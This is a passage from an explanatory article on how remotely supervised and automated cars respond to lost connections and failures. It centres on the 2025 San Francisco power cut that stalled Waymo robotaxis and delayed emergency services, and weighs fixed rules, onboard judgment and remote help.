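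Brettin and colleagues stress that these percentages aren't real crash rates. Many scenes come from the same pair of cars a moment apart, and the simulation doesn't cover how often a connection fails. As a rough calculation, suppose another car is following half the time, and one in four connections lost with a car behind ends in a collision. If the connection dropped once every 38,000 miles, the rule would cause about 3.3 collisions per million miles. That equals the rate at which American vehicles were in police-reported crashes of all kinds in 2022, although many of the collisions caused by the rule would be minor.

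Braking more gently protects the driver behind but endangers people ahead. From 50 km/h, braking half as hard doubles the stopping distance from 28 to 57 metres, and nobody is steering. Researchers in Munich have proposed that the remote driver always keep a clear path in which the car could stop by itself. That helps with obstacles ahead, but the car must still brake hard if the path is short, and keeping a long path clear in city traffic may be impossible.

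The simulation is an argument against relying on an abrupt stop as the only safeguard, but not against stopping, since continuing without a driver would be worse than any of these options. A car with a complete automated driving system has a better option, because it can still drive to a suitable place after losing its connection.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars do have such a system, and their remote staff give advice instead of steering. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks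 in its early days "out of an abundance of caution". The checks had worked during smaller outages.

This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog left some of them standing in traffic. The fleet still crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The county's transportation authority counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis (SFCTA, 2026), but that figure appears to be the number of stops lasting at least two minutes, and one car can stop several times. Either way, there was roughly one long stop for every five dark signals the fleet crossed.

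According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars by March. Suppose one operator serves 40 cars and each request for help takes a minute. If each car needs help once every four hours, the operator is busy for ten minutes an hour. If a power cut means that every car needs help after each five minutes of driving, the operator can still answer only 60 requests an hour. Each car then gets an answer about every 40 minutes and spends 35 of them waiting, so most of the fleet is stopped at any given time.

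The stalled cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to come and move the car. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told its cars to pull over.

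None of this would show up in Waymo's crash record, but a patient can die because an ambulance is delayed by 40 minutes, even if every robotaxi involved is stationary. Koopman and Widen had warned of this in 2024, after a concert overloaded a mobile network and stranded a group of robotaxis on another street. They asked what would happen if an earthquake or other disaster cut communications or power to traffic signals.

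Waymo's main fix was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation. It also improved staffing for large incidents and training for its hotline workers. Since July 2026, California law has required robotaxi companies to run a phone line where emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. The city's fire and emergency departments also wanted Waymo's software to receive their warnings to avoid an area, but Waymo's representative wouldn't commit to this at a hearing in March.

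These changes deal well with a repeat of the same event, but they offer less protection if the mobile network also fails, because cars then can't reach the extra staff. The network did fail in parts of the city that weekend, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

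### A fixed response, a judgment or a call for help

A fixed rule is the easiest to check and needs the least information, but the same action can be right in one place and dangerous in another. A car that always stops and stays where it is would not have dragged the woman in San Francisco, but it would also block an ambulance.

A car that judges the context can still get it wrong, as Cruise's did. A collision can block or damage the sensors, so the car may have to choose its response with unusually poor information. Engineers can allow for that by comparing how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a car that stays in its lane after a crash has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury because someone runs into it. If moving with a person underneath would almost certainly injure them seriously, the car should move only if the chance that someone is there is below about one in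 10,000. Cruise's software had lost track of a pedestrian at the moment of impact, so it had no basis for being that sure nobody was underneath.

Remote workers can notice things the software misses, but they are useful only for decisions that can wait. A worker in Arizona could not have braked for the woman in the 0.78 seconds after she landed, but could have looked at the video if the car had stayed stopped for five more seconds. Remote workers also make mistakes. One wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a stopped school bus had no active signals.

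A car that asks for help also needs a rule for what to do if no one answers. If a person may be underneath it, the car should keep waiting, because moving could do irreversible harm. At a dark traffic signal, it should eventually go when the way is clear, as a human driver would. Otherwise it could wait for ever, like the car with the strict planner behind the delivery van. A single time limit for all requests would be wrong in one of these cases.

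Developers also need to consider what happens when many cars follow the same rule at once. In the power cut, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy. Clearing the jam could require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately. Tests with one car would not reveal this problem, but a company could look for it by simulating a whole fleet that loses traffic signals, its connection or its remote staff at the same time.
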